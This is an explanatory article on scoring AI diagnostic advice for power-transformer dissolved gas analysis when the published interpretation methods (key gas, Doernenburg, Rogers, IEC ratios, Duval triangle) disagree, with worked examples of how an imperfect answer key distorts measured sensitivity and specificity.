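# Evaluating AI diagnostic advice when expert methods disagree on the right answer

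## How a diagnosis is scored, and what a faulty answer key does to the score

A power transformer raises or lowers the voltage in an electricity network. Large ones sit in tanks of insulating oil, and when something inside a tank overheats or sparks, the oil breaks down and gives off gases that dissolve in it. In dissolved gas analysis (DGA), engineers measure these gases in an oil sample to diagnose the fault without switching off or opening the transformer. They infer the fault type from the gas concentrations using a published rule called an interpretation method. Several such methods are in common use, and they often produce different diagnoses for the same sample.

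Developers now build AI tools for diagnosis, and testing one means comparing its diagnoses with an answer key. When the standard methods disagree, it is unclear which answer the key should contain. Medicine has had this problem for decades, and much of the theory comes from that field.

### One oil sample, several diagnoses

*Comparative Performance Study of Dissolved Gas Analysis (DGA) Methods* (Wajid, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) applied seven interpretation methods to gas readings from 22 transformers in Pakistan. The sample from transformer T-18 contained 152 parts per million of hydrogen, 140 of methane, 95 of ethane, 282 of ethylene and 67 of acetylene. The results table lists "Arc" for the Doernenburg ratio method and a thermal fault above 700 °C for the Rogers ratio method, although both methods use ratios between gases. Other methods gave partial discharge and a milder thermal fault.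 The paper reports no internal inspection of the unit.

The difference matters to the substation's operator because an arc inside the tank produces extreme heat and a great deal of gas. Ward, El-Faraskoury and colleagues (2021) warn in *Towards Precise Interpretation of Oil Transformers via Novel Combined Techniques* that the pressure can cause an explosion.

Suppose an AI adviser reads the same five numbers and reports arcing. The same answer for the same transformer is right if the evaluator uses the Doernenburg result as the key and wrong if the evaluator uses the Rogers result.

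Wajid and colleagues published accuracy figures of 50% for Doernenburg, 68% for Rogers and 90% for the best of the seven methods. It is unclear what these figures measure, because the 11 and 15 "right predictions" behind the first two equal the number of units for which each method returned any diagnosis. If they counted every diagnosis as right, then they counted both "Arc" and "thermal fault" as right for T-18.

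### The terms

The reference standard is whatever an evaluator scores a diagnosis against. A "gold standard" is a reference standard that people treat as free of error. The review *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that evaluators usually assume the reference is 100% accurate, so every disagreement counts against the test under study. However, Olayinka (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*, notes that current reporting guidance for medical AI prefers "reference standard" to "ground truth" wherever the labels can be uncertain.

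The basic tool of scoring is a two-by-two table.

| | Unit is faulty | Unit is sound |
|---|---|---|
| AI reports a fault | true positive | false positive |
| AI reports no fault | false negative | true negative |

Sensitivity is the share of faulty units that the AI reports as faulty, or true positives divided by the total of the "faulty" column. Specificity is the share of sound units that it reports as sound, or true negatives divided by the total of the "sound" column. Prevalence is the share of all units that are faulty. An evaluator can use the same table to score one fault type at a time. For arcing, units with arcing go in the first column and all others, including those with other faults, go in the second.

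Reporting guidelines for diagnostic studies recommend printing the whole table, because any single summary figure also depends on the mix of cases. The review *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis* found that many studies did not give enough numbers to fill in the table.

Sorting units under these column headings requires knowing which units are faulty. Usually the evaluator knows only the reference standard's results, and uses those in the headings instead.

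### A good adviser scored against a weaker key

In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 transformers, 200 are faulty. The reference method has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%, while the AI has 95% for both. Among faulty units, the AI is equally likely to be right whether the reference was right or wrong, and the same is true among sound units. The table below splits the fleet by actual condition and by the reference method's result. Some counts are fractions because they are expected averages.

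| True state | Reference result | Units | AI reports a fault | AI reports no fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | Faulty | 170 | 161.5 | 8.5 |
| Faulty | Sound | 30 | 28.5 | 1.5 |
| Sound | Faulty | 80 | 4 | 76 |
| Sound | Sound | 720 | 36 | 684 |

The evaluator cannot see the first column and counts 250 units as faulty (170 + 80). The AI flags 165.5 of them (161.5 + 4), so its measured sensitivity is 165.5/250, or 66%, although it actually detects 95% of faults. The evaluator counts the other 750 units as sound (30 + 720), and the AI passes 685.5 of them (1.5 + 684), for a measured specificity of 91%.

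Most of the AI's apparent misses are false alarms by the reference. Of the 84.5 units where the reference reported a fault and the AI did not, 76 were sound. The two disagree on 149 units in total, and the score counts all of them as AI errors, although the AI is right in 104.5 of them, or 70%.

Lim, Wannapinij and colleagues (2013), in *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests*, give a smaller medical example in which a faulty answer key lowers specificity. Of 200 people, 100 have the disease. The old test finds 80 of them, and the new test finds 95, including 19 of the 20 the old test missed. Neither test raises any false alarms. But when the new test is scored against the old one, those 19 patients count as false alarms, so its specificity is calculated as 101/120, or 84%, instead of 100%.

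Researchers discarded a blood test (an ELISA) for melioidosis, a bacterial infection, after it showed a specificity of 73% against laboratory culture, then the gold standard. Lim and colleagues later reanalysed data from 320 patients with a statistical model that did not assume culture was perfect. They estimated that culture found only about 62% of cases and that the ELISA's true specificity was about 95%, though these estimates depend on the assumption that culture never gives a false positive. In the same article, they reanalysed an older study in which three radiologists read chest images from asbestos workers. With the first radiologist's readings as the answer key, the other two had sensitivities of 52% and 60%. Under the model, their estimated sensitivities were 63% and 74%, and the first radiologist's was 75%.

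### Why rare faults make it worse

Keep the same AI and the same reference method, and change only how many of the 1,000 transformers are faulty.

| Units truly faulty | AI's measured sensitivity | AI's measured specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (5%) | 33% | 94% |
| 200 (20%) | 66% | 91% |
| 500 (50%) | 86% | 82% |

The AI's true figures are both 95% in every row. When faults are rare, the reference's false alarms outnumber the faults it correctly flags. In the first row, the reference flags 137.5 units, 95 of which are sound. Each time the AI correctly passes one of these sound units, it is scored as having missed a fault.

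*Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of calculation to radiology, where hospitals have begun to let language models produce the answer key from old reports. The paper simulates 10,000 cases and a diagnostic model that never errs. When 10% of patients have the disease and the key wrongly marks a tenth of the healthy patients as diseased, the model's measured sensitivity is about 53%, because the key lists 1,000 real cases and 900 false ones, and the model flags only the real ones. When 90% of patients have the disease, a key that misses a tenth of the real cases lowers the model's measured specificity to the same 53%.

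So two utilities could test the same tool against the same interpretation method and publish very different sensitivities, only because one has an older, more fault-prone fleet.

### The imitator

An AI that had learned to reproduce the reference method exactly would flag the same 250 units and pass the same 750. Its measured sensitivity and specificity would both be 100%, but its true sensitivity and specificity would be the same as the reference method's.

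| | True sensitivity | True specificity | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better adviser | 95% | 95% | 66% | 91% |
| Imitator | 85% | 90% | 100% | 100% |

An imperfect key can therefore score a better adviser too low and an imitator too high. Here it does both and reverses their order, so a buyer who relied on the last two columns would choose the tool that misses three times as many faults.

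Few AIs imitate the key perfectly, but developers commonly train an AI on labels from the same source as the key, which pushes it toward imitation. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, reviewed 44 studies of AI that looks for inflammation at the root tips of teeth. In 34 of them, the key was either a human reading of the same image the AI saw or could not be determined. If a lesion does not show on the X-ray, both the human and the AI miss it, and the score counts that as agreement. One commercial product family reached a sensitivity of 92.3% against people reading the same images, but 47.9% in another study whose key came from three-dimensional scans that specialists read blind. The two studies also differed in size, patients and design, so the key may not explain the whole gap.

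Alkhattab and Bokhary give a formula for what a high score means if the AI does nothing but follow its labels:

true sensitivity = (measured sensitivity × key's sensitivity) + (1 − measured specificity) × (1 − key's sensitivity)

The first term covers faults that the key caught and the AI repeated. The second covers faults that the key missed and the AI flagged by chance, at its false-alarm rate. For the perfect imitator above, the formula gives the reference's 85%. For a dental AI with a measured sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, scored against readers who see only 27% of the disease that tissue samples reveal, it gives 26%. This figure describes a scenario and cannot be used to correct the measured score, because a real model may find some of the disease its labellers missed.

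*An adaptive multi-fuzzy logic model for diagnosing transformer faults* (Nguyen, Le and Phung, 2026) reports 99.4% accuracy on 160 test cases for a system that combines five interpretation methods. It describes the fault labels in one place as "based on standards and expert analysis" and in another as confirmed. If the labels record what inspectors found, 99.4% is a remarkable result. To the extent that the labels come from the standards' own rules, the score measures how well the system reproduces those rules. Readers cannot tell which is the case from the percentage alone. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) likewise argues that a 94% score against contested pathology labels is informative but does not mean that the outputs match clinical reality 94% of the time.

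The choice of answer key can also change whether AI advice appears to help people. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), 51 high-school students judged 50 knee X-rays for arthritis, with and without a deliberately imperfect AI. The researchers first scored the students' answers against labels from the public image collection that had also supplied the AI's training labels. By that key, the AI's help raised accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, a statistically significant gain. They then scored the same answers against the judgments of a new panel of three radiology readers. The panel found 23 of the images too ambiguous to judge, and on the other 27 accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not significant in the main analysis.

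Part of that change came from dropping images, since the gain on those 27 was not significant under the old labels either. But the gain was still not significant when the researchers put all 23 ambiguous images back, whether they labelled them all healthy or all diseased. Most of the original benefit had come from those 23, where the AI steered students towards the collection's label. The panel members agreed with each other only slightly, and Baltay and colleagues do not claim that their key is the better one.

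### When the damage is repairable

Some comparisons between AIs still come out in the right order when the answer key is faulty. If we add a second independent AI to the worked example, with a true sensitivity and specificity of 90%, its measured values are 64% and 87%, compared with 66% and 91% for the better AI. The order is right, but a five-point gap in sensitivity has shrunk to less than two points. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* reports similar results from simulations. Differences in sensitivity and specificity between two tests were preserved fairly well under an imperfect reference, and strong bias appeared only when one test's errors were closely correlated with the reference's and the other's were not, as when the better adviser is compared with the imitator.

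If the evaluator knows the answer key's error rates, algebra can correct much of the resulting error in the score. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* (Sherwin, 2022) derives a formula for the true number of faulty units. With the figures above, it gives (1,000 × 0.90 − 750)/(0.85 + 0.90 − 1) = 200, the correct number. A similar calculation recovers the AI's sensitivity. The AI flags 230 units, of which the reference passed 64.5, so its sensitivity is (230 × 0.90 − 64.5)/(200 × 0.75) = 95%.

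*Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* explains that corrections of this kind require known error rates for the key and conditional independence between the key's errors and the AI's. Conditional independence means that, once the true state is fixed, an error in one carries no information about errors in the other. The imitator breaks this second condition. Applying the same correction to its 250 flagged units gives a sensitivity of 150%, which is obviously impossible. But an AI that copied the reference on one unit in five, and judged the rest independently with a sensitivity of 80%, would have a corrected sensitivity of 94%, which is plausible enough that nobody would notice the true figure was 81%.

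### Five views on what to do instead

Nobody has established the error rates for T-18, and the independence of the seven methods is doubtful because they all start from the same gas readings. There are five broad views on how to evaluate advice in such a case.

1. Check the physical facts: open the tank, or examine the unit after it fails, and score the advice against what the inspectors find.
2. Let experts agree: have several specialists study the case, and use the diagnosis they settle on as the key.
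3. Estimate the hidden truth: treat the real fault as unobserved, and use a statistical model to infer the error rates of every method, expert and AI from the pattern of their answers.
4. Keep the disagreement in the score: if specialists split between arcing and overheating, give the AI credit according to that split instead of forcing one answer.
5. Judge by the decision: ask whether the operator who followed the advice repaired, retested or left the unit running to better effect than without it.

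## How gases in transformer oil become a diagnosis

The conflicting diagnoses for T-18 all came from one list of gas concentrations. Interpretation methods differ in which gases they compare and where they set the limits between faults, and a small difference in either can change the diagnosis from arcing to overheating.

### Why a fault produces gas

At its simplest, a power transformer is two coils of wire around an iron core. Alternating current in one coil magnetises the core in one direction and then the other, and the changing magnetism induces a voltage in the other coil. The coil with more turns has the higher voltage. Paper insulates the wire, and the coils and core sit in a tank of oil. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Transformer Maintenance* (2000), a manual for staff at US government power plants, the oil insulates, carries away heat and helps to put out arcs.

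Mineral oil is a blend of hydrocarbons. Heat or an electrical discharge breaks some of their chemical bonds, and the fragments quickly recombine into small gas molecules. *Mineral oil-filled electrical equipment in service* (2022), the main international standard for interpreting these gases, explains why the mixture depends on the fault's energy. Engineers know this International Electrotechnical Commission standard as IEC 60599. Weak discharges mostly break the bonds between carbon and hydrogen, which takes 338 kilojoules per mole, so hydrogen accumulates. Gases with bonds between carbon atoms need more energy to form, at 607 kilojoules per mole for ethane, which has a single bond, 720 for ethylene, which has a double bond, and 960 for acetylene, which has a triple bond.

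| Gas | Formula | What it mainly points to |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen | H2 | weak discharges, though most faults produce some |
| Methane | CH4 | mild overheating, from about 150 °C |
| Ethane | C2H6 | overheating from about 250 °C |
| Ethylene | C2H4 | overheating from about 350 °C, and strongly above 500 °C |
| Acetylene | C2H2 | arcs; very hot spots produce traces |
| Carbon monoxide and dioxide | CO, CO2 | overheated paper |

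Acetylene is the best sign of an arc because it needs at least 800 to 1,200 °C to form in quantity, followed by rapid cooling. An arc provides both because its core reaches several thousand degrees while the liquid oil around it stays below 400 °C. Paper breaks down at much lower temperatures than oil. Its molecules start to break at a significant rate above 105 °C, and it turns to carbon above 300 °C.

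Real faults almost always produce a mixture of gases, and IEC notes that existing thermodynamic models cannot predict its composition accurately. The temperature falls with distance from the fault, so oil near a hot spot gives off different gases from oil further away. A large volume of warm oil can also produce as much gas as a small volume of hot oil, and the Bureau of Reclamation warns that analysts cannot distinguish the two from gas analysis. Gas can also form without a fault. For example, steel reacting with water has released large quantities of hydrogen in transformers that had never been switched on.

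Because theory cannot predict the mixture, engineers built the interpretation methods from experience, by matching gas readings to what inspectors found in damaged units.

### The fault codes

IEC sorts faults into six classes, based on internal inspections of hundreds of pieces of faulty equipment. Each class leaves its own visible marks.

| Code | Fault | What an inspector may see |
|---|---|---|
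| PD | partial discharge | waxy deposits on the paper |
| D1 | low-energy discharge | pinholes or carbon tracks in paper, carbon particles in oil |
| D2 | high-energy discharge | extensive burning, melted metal |
| T1 | thermal fault below 300 °C | brownish paper |
| T2 | thermal fault from 300 to 700 °C | carbonised paper |
| T3 | thermal fault above 700 °C | carbonised oil, discoloured or melted metal |

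"Partial discharge" here means a faint glow discharge in gas bubbles or voids. Small sparks through the oil count as D1, although engineers often call them partial discharges too.

Before using the codes to describe a fault, engineers check whether there is one by comparing the gas levels with those in healthy transformers and seeing whether they are rising. Skipping this step can cause false alarms because the Duval triangle, described below, has no zone for normal ageing, as *Discernment of transformer oil stray gassing anomalies using machine learning classification techniques* points out. The Bureau of Reclamation similarly warns that the Rogers ratios can indicate what kind of fault a transformer has but not whether it has one. It also advises against deciding on a ratio alone if either gas is below ten times the smallest amount the laboratory can detect. That threshold is about 50 parts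 per million (ppm) for hydrogen and 10 ppm for each of the hydrocarbon gases.

### Key gas

The key gas method compares the sample with a typical profile for each fault. Nguyen, Le and Phung (2026), in *Optimized Fuzzy Logic Approach with the IEEE Key Gas Method*, give the profiles that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) adopted, as percentages of the combustible gas:

| Fault | Hydrogen | Methane | Ethane | Ethylene | Acetylene | Carbon monoxide |
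|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial discharge | 85 | 13 | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| Discharge (arcing) | 60 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 30 | – |
| Overheated oil | 2 | 16 | 19 | 63 | – | – |
| Overheated paper and oil | – | – | – | – | – | 92 |

Few real samples match a profile closely, and the method has no exact rule for how close a match must be. Nguyen and colleagues report that software versions misclassify or fail to classify up to half of cases, and that experts applying the method by hand err in about 30%. Some of the errors come from including carbon monoxide in the percentages. In a test of 15 samples, the method was right on seven with carbon monoxide included and on 12 without it.

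A cruder version is based only on the most abundant gas. *Comparative Analysis Using Various Dissolved Gas Analysis Methods to Determine Transformer Fault* (Mohamed, Abu Bakar and Ali, 2021) uses this version, in which hydrogen means partial discharge, acetylene means arcing, ethylene means overheated oil and carbon monoxide means overheated paper. The rule gives no diagnosis if methane or ethane is the most abundant.

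### The ratio methods

Ratio methods divide one gas by another, so the result depends on the mixture and not on the total amount. *Online Dissolved Gas Analysis (DGA) Monitoring System* (2019) defines the five ratios that the common methods use and describes their interpretation as highly empirical.

The Doernenburg method uses four of them. Mohamed and colleagues give these limits:

| Diagnosis | Methane / hydrogen | Acetylene / ethylene | Acetylene / methane | Ethane / acetylene |
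|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal fault | above 1 | below 0.75 | below 0.3 | above 0.4 |
| Partial discharge | below 0.1 | any | below 0.3 | above 0.4 |
| Arcing | 0.1 to 1 | above 0.75 | above 0.3 | below 0.4 |

All four ratios must fit the same row. The method also has two entry conditions on the gas levels and ratios. Nguyen and colleagues note in their paper on combining five methods that a sample that fails them is "non-diagnosable". The method does not distinguish between strong and weak discharges, or between temperatures.

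The Rogers method keeps two of Doernenburg's ratios and adds ethylene/ethane, which rises with temperature. In the IEEE version, the limits are:

| Diagnosis | Acetylene / ethylene | Methane / hydrogen | Ethylene / ethane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | below 0.1 | 0.1 to 1 | below 1 |
| Partial discharge | below 0.1 | below 0.1 | below 1 |
| High-energy arcing | 0.1 to 3 | 0.1 to 1 | above 3 |
| Low-temperature thermal fault | below 0.1 | 0.1 to 1 | 1 to 3 |
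| Thermal fault below 700 °C | below 0.1 | above 1 | 1 to 3 |
| Thermal fault above 700 °C | below 0.1 | above 1 | above 3 |

The table has no row for low-energy discharge. Many combinations of the three ratios also match no row, and the method then gives no diagnosis, even if other evidence makes the fault obvious.

The current IEC table uses the same three ratios with different limits:

| Code | Acetylene / ethylene | Methane / hydrogen | Ethylene / ethane |
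|---|---|---|---|
| PD | any | below 0.1 | below 0.2 |
| D1 | above 1 | 0.1 to 0.5 | above 1 |
| D2 | 0.6 to 2.5 | 0.1 to 1 | above 2 |
| T1 | any | above 1, or any | below 1 |
| T2 | below 0.1 | above 1 | 1 to 4 |
| T3 | below 0.2 | above 1 | above 4 |

The D1 and D2 rows overlap, so a sample with ratios of 2, 0.3 and 5 fits both, and the standard calls for reporting both. A single method can therefore return two answers, one answer or none.

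For samples that fit no row, IEC offers a simpler table that separates only partial discharges, other discharges and thermal faults. A methane/hydrogen ratio below 0.2 indicates partial discharge. An acetylene/ethylene ratio above 0.2 indicates another kind of discharge, and one below 0.2 indicates a thermal fault. The standard also suggests plotting the sample on a chart to see which fault it lies closest to.

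### The Duval triangle and pentagon

The Duval triangle uses only methane, ethylene and acetylene. The engineer adds up the three concentrations, works out each gas's percentage of the total, and plots the result as a point in a triangle divided into zones. Duval (2002), in *A Review of Faults Detectable by Gas-in-Oil Analysis in Transformers*, gives these borders:

| Zone | Acetylene | Ethylene |
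|---|---|---|
| PD | methane is 98% or more | |
| T1 | below 4% | below 20% |
| T2 | below 4% | 20 to 50% |
| T3 | below 15% | above 50% |
| D1 | above 13% | below 23% |
| D2 | above 13% | 23 to 40% |
| D2 (continued) | above 29% | above 40% |
| DT | everything else | |

DT stands for a mixture of thermal and electrical faults. Because the zones fill the whole triangle, every sample with any of the three gases gets a diagnosis. Mohamed and colleagues call this a closed system and add that the diagnosis may still be wrong. A sample that the Rogers method could not diagnose is assigned to the nearest zone, and only the plot shows that it was a marginal case.

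The Duval pentagon adds hydrogen and ethane to the triangle's three gases. Each of the five gases has an axis running out from the centre, and the engineer marks the gas's percentage of the total along it. Joining the marks gives a five-sided shape, and the zone containing the shape's centre of gravity gives the diagnosis. The pentagon uses more of the laboratory's data than the triangle, but it still loses some information because very different mixtures can have the same centre of gravity.

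Further triangles and a second pentagon make finer distinctions, such as whether a hot spot has carbonised the paper. In *Probabilistic Prognostics and Health Management of Power Transformers*, Kashiwagi, Michalski and colleagues (2025) apply them in sequence and treat a conflict between the triangles and pentagons as a sign that the transformer may have several faults. They also note that some newer zones, including those that separate arcing in paper from arcing in oil, are not yet in the IEC or IEEE standards. The scope of the current IEEE guide (2019) lists key gases, the Rogers ratios and the Duval triangle, so a utility that follows the guide still has several methods to choose from.

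### Two transformers that somebody opened

Duval lists 20 additional cases from the literature in which an inspection identified the fault. In one, inspectors found electrical discharges on loose bolts. In another, they found overheated leads, the conductors that connect the windings to other parts. The gas readings were, in ppm:

| | Hydrogen | Methane | Ethane | Ethylene | Acetylene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
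| Loose bolts | 400 | 40 | 6 | 60 | 200 |
| Overheated leads | 30 | 200 | 114 | 308 | 8 |

These readings give the following ratios:

| Ratio | Loose bolts | Overheated leads |
|---|---|---|
| Methane / hydrogen | 0.10 | 6.7 |
| Acetylene / ethylene | 3.3 | 0.03 |
| Acetylene / methane | 5.0 | 0.04 |
| Ethane / acetylene | 0.03 | 14 |
| Ethylene / ethane | 10 | 2.7 |

For the triangle, the loose-bolts sample is 13% methane, 20% ethylene and 67% acetylene. The overheated-leads sample is 39% methane, 60% ethylene and 2% acetylene. Applying each method's limits gives:

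| Method | Loose bolts | Overheated leads |
|---|---|---|
| Key gas, largest gas only | partial discharge | overheated oil |
| Key gas, IEEE profiles | arcing | overheated oil |
| Doernenburg | arcing | thermal fault |
| Rogers, IEEE version | no diagnosis | thermal fault below 700 °C |
| IEC ratios | D1 | T2 (300 to 700 °C) |
| Duval triangle | D1 | T3 (above 700 °C) |

The Bureau of Reclamation lists sparking between bad connections as a typical low-energy discharge, so D1 is probably the best description of the loose bolts the inspectors found. The IEC ratios and the triangle both give D1. Doernenburg's "arcing" is compatible with D1 but does not indicate how strong the discharge is, which matters to an operator deciding how urgently to act.

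The two key gas rules disagree because hydrogen is the most abundant gas but acetylene is also high. Excluding carbon monoxide, the sample is 57% hydrogen and 28% acetylene, close to the 60% and 30% in the IEEE profile for arcing. The cruder rule doesn't account for the acetylene, so it gives a diagnosis of partial discharge, the mildest electrical fault.

The Rogers method yields no diagnosis because the acetylene/ethylene ratio is 3.3 and the arcing row only covers ratios up to 3. If ethylene were 67 ppm instead of 60, the ratio would fall just below 3 and the diagnosis would be high-energy arcing. At 72 ppm, the triangle's diagnosis would also change from D1 to D2, while the diagnosis from the IEC ratios would stay at D1.

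The methane/hydrogen ratio is exactly 0.1, the limit in several of these tables. The diagnoses above count 0.1 as inside the range "0.1 to 1" or "0.1 to 0.5". If the laboratory had measured 39 ppm of methane instead of 40, both Doernenburg and the IEC ratios would have returned no diagnosis. One ppm is about the smallest amount of methane the laboratory can detect. IEC's simpler table would not resolve this, because the sample meets its conditions for both partial discharge and other discharges. The triangle does not use hydrogen and would still give D1.

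**Overheated leads.** Every method finds overheating here, but they disagree about the temperature. Rogers and IEC rely on the ethylene/ethane ratio, which is 2.7, below their respective limits of 3 and 4 for the hottest faults. The triangle leaves out ethane, and ethylene makes up 60% of the three gases it uses, above the 50% border for T3. Nguyen and colleagues consider the missing ethane a weakness of the triangle in diagnosing thermal faults.

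The inspection record lists "overheating of leads" without a temperature, so an evaluator who used it as the answer key could mark "thermal fault" as correct but could not choose between T2 and T3. The choice matters in practice because oil is far easier to replace than the paper around a winding. Duval found that readings in the T3 zone generally came from hot spots in oil, and readings in the T1 and T2 zones from hot spots in paper.

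Engineers often look at the ratio of carbon dioxide to carbon monoxide for evidence of damaged paper. In this sample it is 1,040/219, or 4.7. The key gas system from Nguyen and colleagues reports paper involvement in a thermal fault when the ratio is below 3, and their five-method system does so when it is below 7. For these leads, the first system would report no paper involvement and the second would recommend further tests on the paper. Duval advises caution with this ratio because paper faults often, but not always, bring it below 3.

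Both samples also break the Bureau of Reclamation's ten-times rule, because the loose-bolts sample has 6 ppm of ethane and the overheated-leads sample has 8 ppm of acetylene and 30 ppm of hydrogen. This makes some of the ratios less certain, but probably not the ones that make the methods disagree. Ethane in the loose-bolts sample would have to more than triple before ethylene/ethane fell to 3, and ethylene and ethane in the overheated-leads sample are both far above the minimum.

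Two cases cannot show which method is most accurate, particularly when the inventor of one of the methods compiled the list.

### One name, several rules

The Rogers method itself has more than one version. A Bureau of Reclamation manual gives an older one that converts each ratio into a code of 0, 1 or 2 and looks up the three-digit result in a table. This version has a separate code for acetylene/ethylene ratios above 3 and a row for low-energy sparking. The loose-bolts sample's code, 2-0-2, fits that row, so the older version gives the same diagnosis as the triangle, while the other version gives none. According to the manual, a healthy transformer can also produce 2-0-2 if oil leaks in from the tap changer, a switch that adjusts the voltage and produces small arcs in normal use.

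The older IEC codes match those in the Bureau's table. Papers still use them alongside the current limits, but sometimes miscopy them. Mohamed and colleagues print a 1 instead of a 0 for methane/hydrogen in the low-energy row, so the loose-bolts sample no longer fits. Nguyen and colleagues found that an earlier AI system used "0.1 to 3" for a methane/hydrogen range that should have been "0.1 to 1", which made its results inaccurate.

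An answer key therefore has to specify the edition and limits as well as the method's name. For example, T-18's ratios, in the order of the table above, are 0.92, 0.24, 0.48, 1.4 and 2.97. By the limits given here, it fits no row in either the Doernenburg or the Rogers table, yet Wajid and colleagues list a diagnosis for each. They may have used other limits, or their table may contain errors. Even with the published limits, the methods disagree about T-18. The triangle gives a thermal fault above 700 °C, the older Rogers codes give low-energy sparking, and the current IEC ratios give no diagnosis.

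## How often the methods disagree, and what AI tools learn from them

Several research groups have tried to find the best interpretation method by running multiple methods on the same samples and counting the correct diagnoses, but their rankings contradict each other. The methods differ in how they interpret the gases, and the groups also differed in what they counted as correct. Developers train and test AI tools on the same kind of samples and labels, so these problems also affect the tools' scores.

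### Four rankings

The table compares four sets of accuracy scores. The first row gives widely quoted figures for IEC TC 10, a database of faulty equipment that inspectors had opened. Mohamed and colleagues took 100 samples from 14 earlier papers. Nguyen and colleagues scored the standard methods on 760 samples in their paper on combining five methods. Wajid and colleagues used the 22 transformers in Pakistan, including T-18.

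| Samples | What counted as right | Triangle | IEC ratios | Doernenburg | Rogers | Key gas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC TC 10 database | fault found on inspection | 96% | 77% | 71% | 62% | 42% |
| 100 from earlier papers | "actual" fault, origin not stated | 80% | 94% | 94% | 79% | 75% |
| 760 from field records and earlier studies | labels from standards and experts, some from inspections | 80% | 59% | 29% | 38% | 58% |
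| 22 transformers in Pakistan | almost any answer | 81% | 72% | 50% | 68% | 86% |

Doernenburg ties for first in the second row and comes last in the third and fourth. Key gas comes last in the first two rows and first in the fourth.

The fourth row measures how often each method returned an answer, not how often the answer was right. The "right predictions" that Wajid and colleagues report for Doernenburg and Rogers equal the number of samples for which each method returned any answer. The same is true of four of the other five methods they tested, and for the fifth, the IEC ratios, the figure is one higher. A newer "three-ratio" method ranked first overall, with a score of 90%, because it left only two of the 22 samples unanswered.

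Nine of the triangle's 18 "right" answers are not diagnoses. They are marked "NR", an abbreviation the paper never explains. The triangle's other four samples are marked "NI", for "not identified". The triangle's zones cover every possible mixture, so it should have returned a fault for all 13 samples. All 13 fall in the zones for thermal faults, by the borders given in the previous section.

Mohamed and colleagues compared each diagnosis with a stated fault and published separate scores for each fault type. The triangle was right on every thermal fault and on 82% of arcing faults, but on only 36% of partial discharges. It does poorly on partial discharges because they produce mainly hydrogen, which the triangle does not use.

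The triangle's overall score therefore depends heavily on how many partial discharges a collection contains. The published percentages fit a set of 45 thermal faults, 22 partial discharges and 33 cases of arcing. If each method keeps its success rate for each fault type and only the mix changes, the overall scores become:

| Mix (thermal / partial discharge / arcing) | Triangle | IEC ratios | Doernenburg | Rogers | Key gas |
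|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 / 22 / 33, as published | 80% | 94% | 94% | 79% | 75% |
| 80 / 2 / 18 | 95% | 97% | 94% | 90% | 81% |
| 20 / 60 / 20 | 58% | 94% | 97% | 69% | 81% |

The triangle overtakes Doernenburg when most of the faults are thermal, but it comes last, well behind the crude key gas rule, when most are partial discharges. A utility choosing a method from such a study would first need to know which faults its own transformers tend to develop.

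The treatment of unresolved samples matters as much. On the IEC TC 10 cases, Rogers was right 62% of the time, wrong 5% of the time, and gave no diagnosis 33% of the time. Among the samples it did diagnose, it was right 93% of the time (62/67), close to the triangle's 96%. Whether Rogers is a poor method or a good but cautious one depends on whether the evaluator counts a missing diagnosis as an error.

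This probably also explains much of Doernenburg's fall from 94% to 29%. Nguyen and colleagues counted an undefined result as a failure, and Doernenburg is undefined for 13 of the 21 examples they print. They describe the method's two entry conditions, which reject many samples before the ratios are applied. The program Mohamed and colleagues used seems to skip these conditions and apply the ratios directly. Their samples may also have been easier, since authors tend to print examples that illustrate a method well.

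Both studies also merged the fault codes into three broad groups: thermal, discharge and partial discharge. For the overheated leads in the previous section, the triangle's T3 and the IEC ratios' T2 would both count as correct, so the score would not show the disagreement.

The inspected cases in the first row are the best evidence of the four, and they favour the triangle. But Duval also drew the triangle's zones from inspected cases. If he used some of the same ones, the 96% partly measures how well the zones fit the cases he drew them from.

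### Why the methods conflict

Most of the standard rules assume that a transformer has one fault at a time. Suppose that a transformer had both of the faults from Duval's inspected cases, the loose bolts with electrical discharges and the overheated leads, and that their gases simply added up. The oil would contain 430 parts per million (ppm) of hydrogen, 240 of methane, 120 of ethane, 368 of ethylene and 208 of acetylene. The limits in the previous section then give:

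| Method | Diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Key gas, largest gas only | partial discharge |
| Doernenburg | no diagnosis |
| Rogers, IEEE version | high-energy arcing |
| IEC ratios | no diagnosis |
| Duval triangle | mixed thermal and electrical fault |

Only the Duval triangle has a category for the correct diagnosis. The Rogers method gives a more alarming diagnosis than either fault warrants, because the extra ethylene from the leads lowers the acetylene/ethylene ratio into the range for arcing.

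Gas can also enter the main oil from the tap changer, a switch that adjusts voltage and makes small arcs in normal use. It often sits in its own oil compartment inside the tank, and that compartment can leak. Bustamante, Lastra and colleagues (2024) point out in *Use of a Decision Tree to Define Transformer Oil Contamination* that none of the standard methods for identifying faults accounts for such leaks. The IEC guide does give separate typical ranges for acetylene, 2 to 20 ppm for transformers without a leak and 60 to 280 ppm for those with one, but an engineer has to know which range applies.

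When Bustamante and colleagues plotted 95 transformers on the Duval charts, most of those with contaminated oil fell in the zones for electrical discharges, mixed faults or very hot spots. Several methods could indicate the same serious fault in such a transformer when the fault does not exist, and an operator who trusted them might take a sound transformer out of service.

The oil itself can also produce the gas. Hosseini's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Improvements to Standards-Driven DGA Condition Monitoring Methodologies of Oil-Immersed Transformers*, lists "stray gassing" of oil below 200 °C as a separate category. This is a problem for any method that can only diagnose faults.

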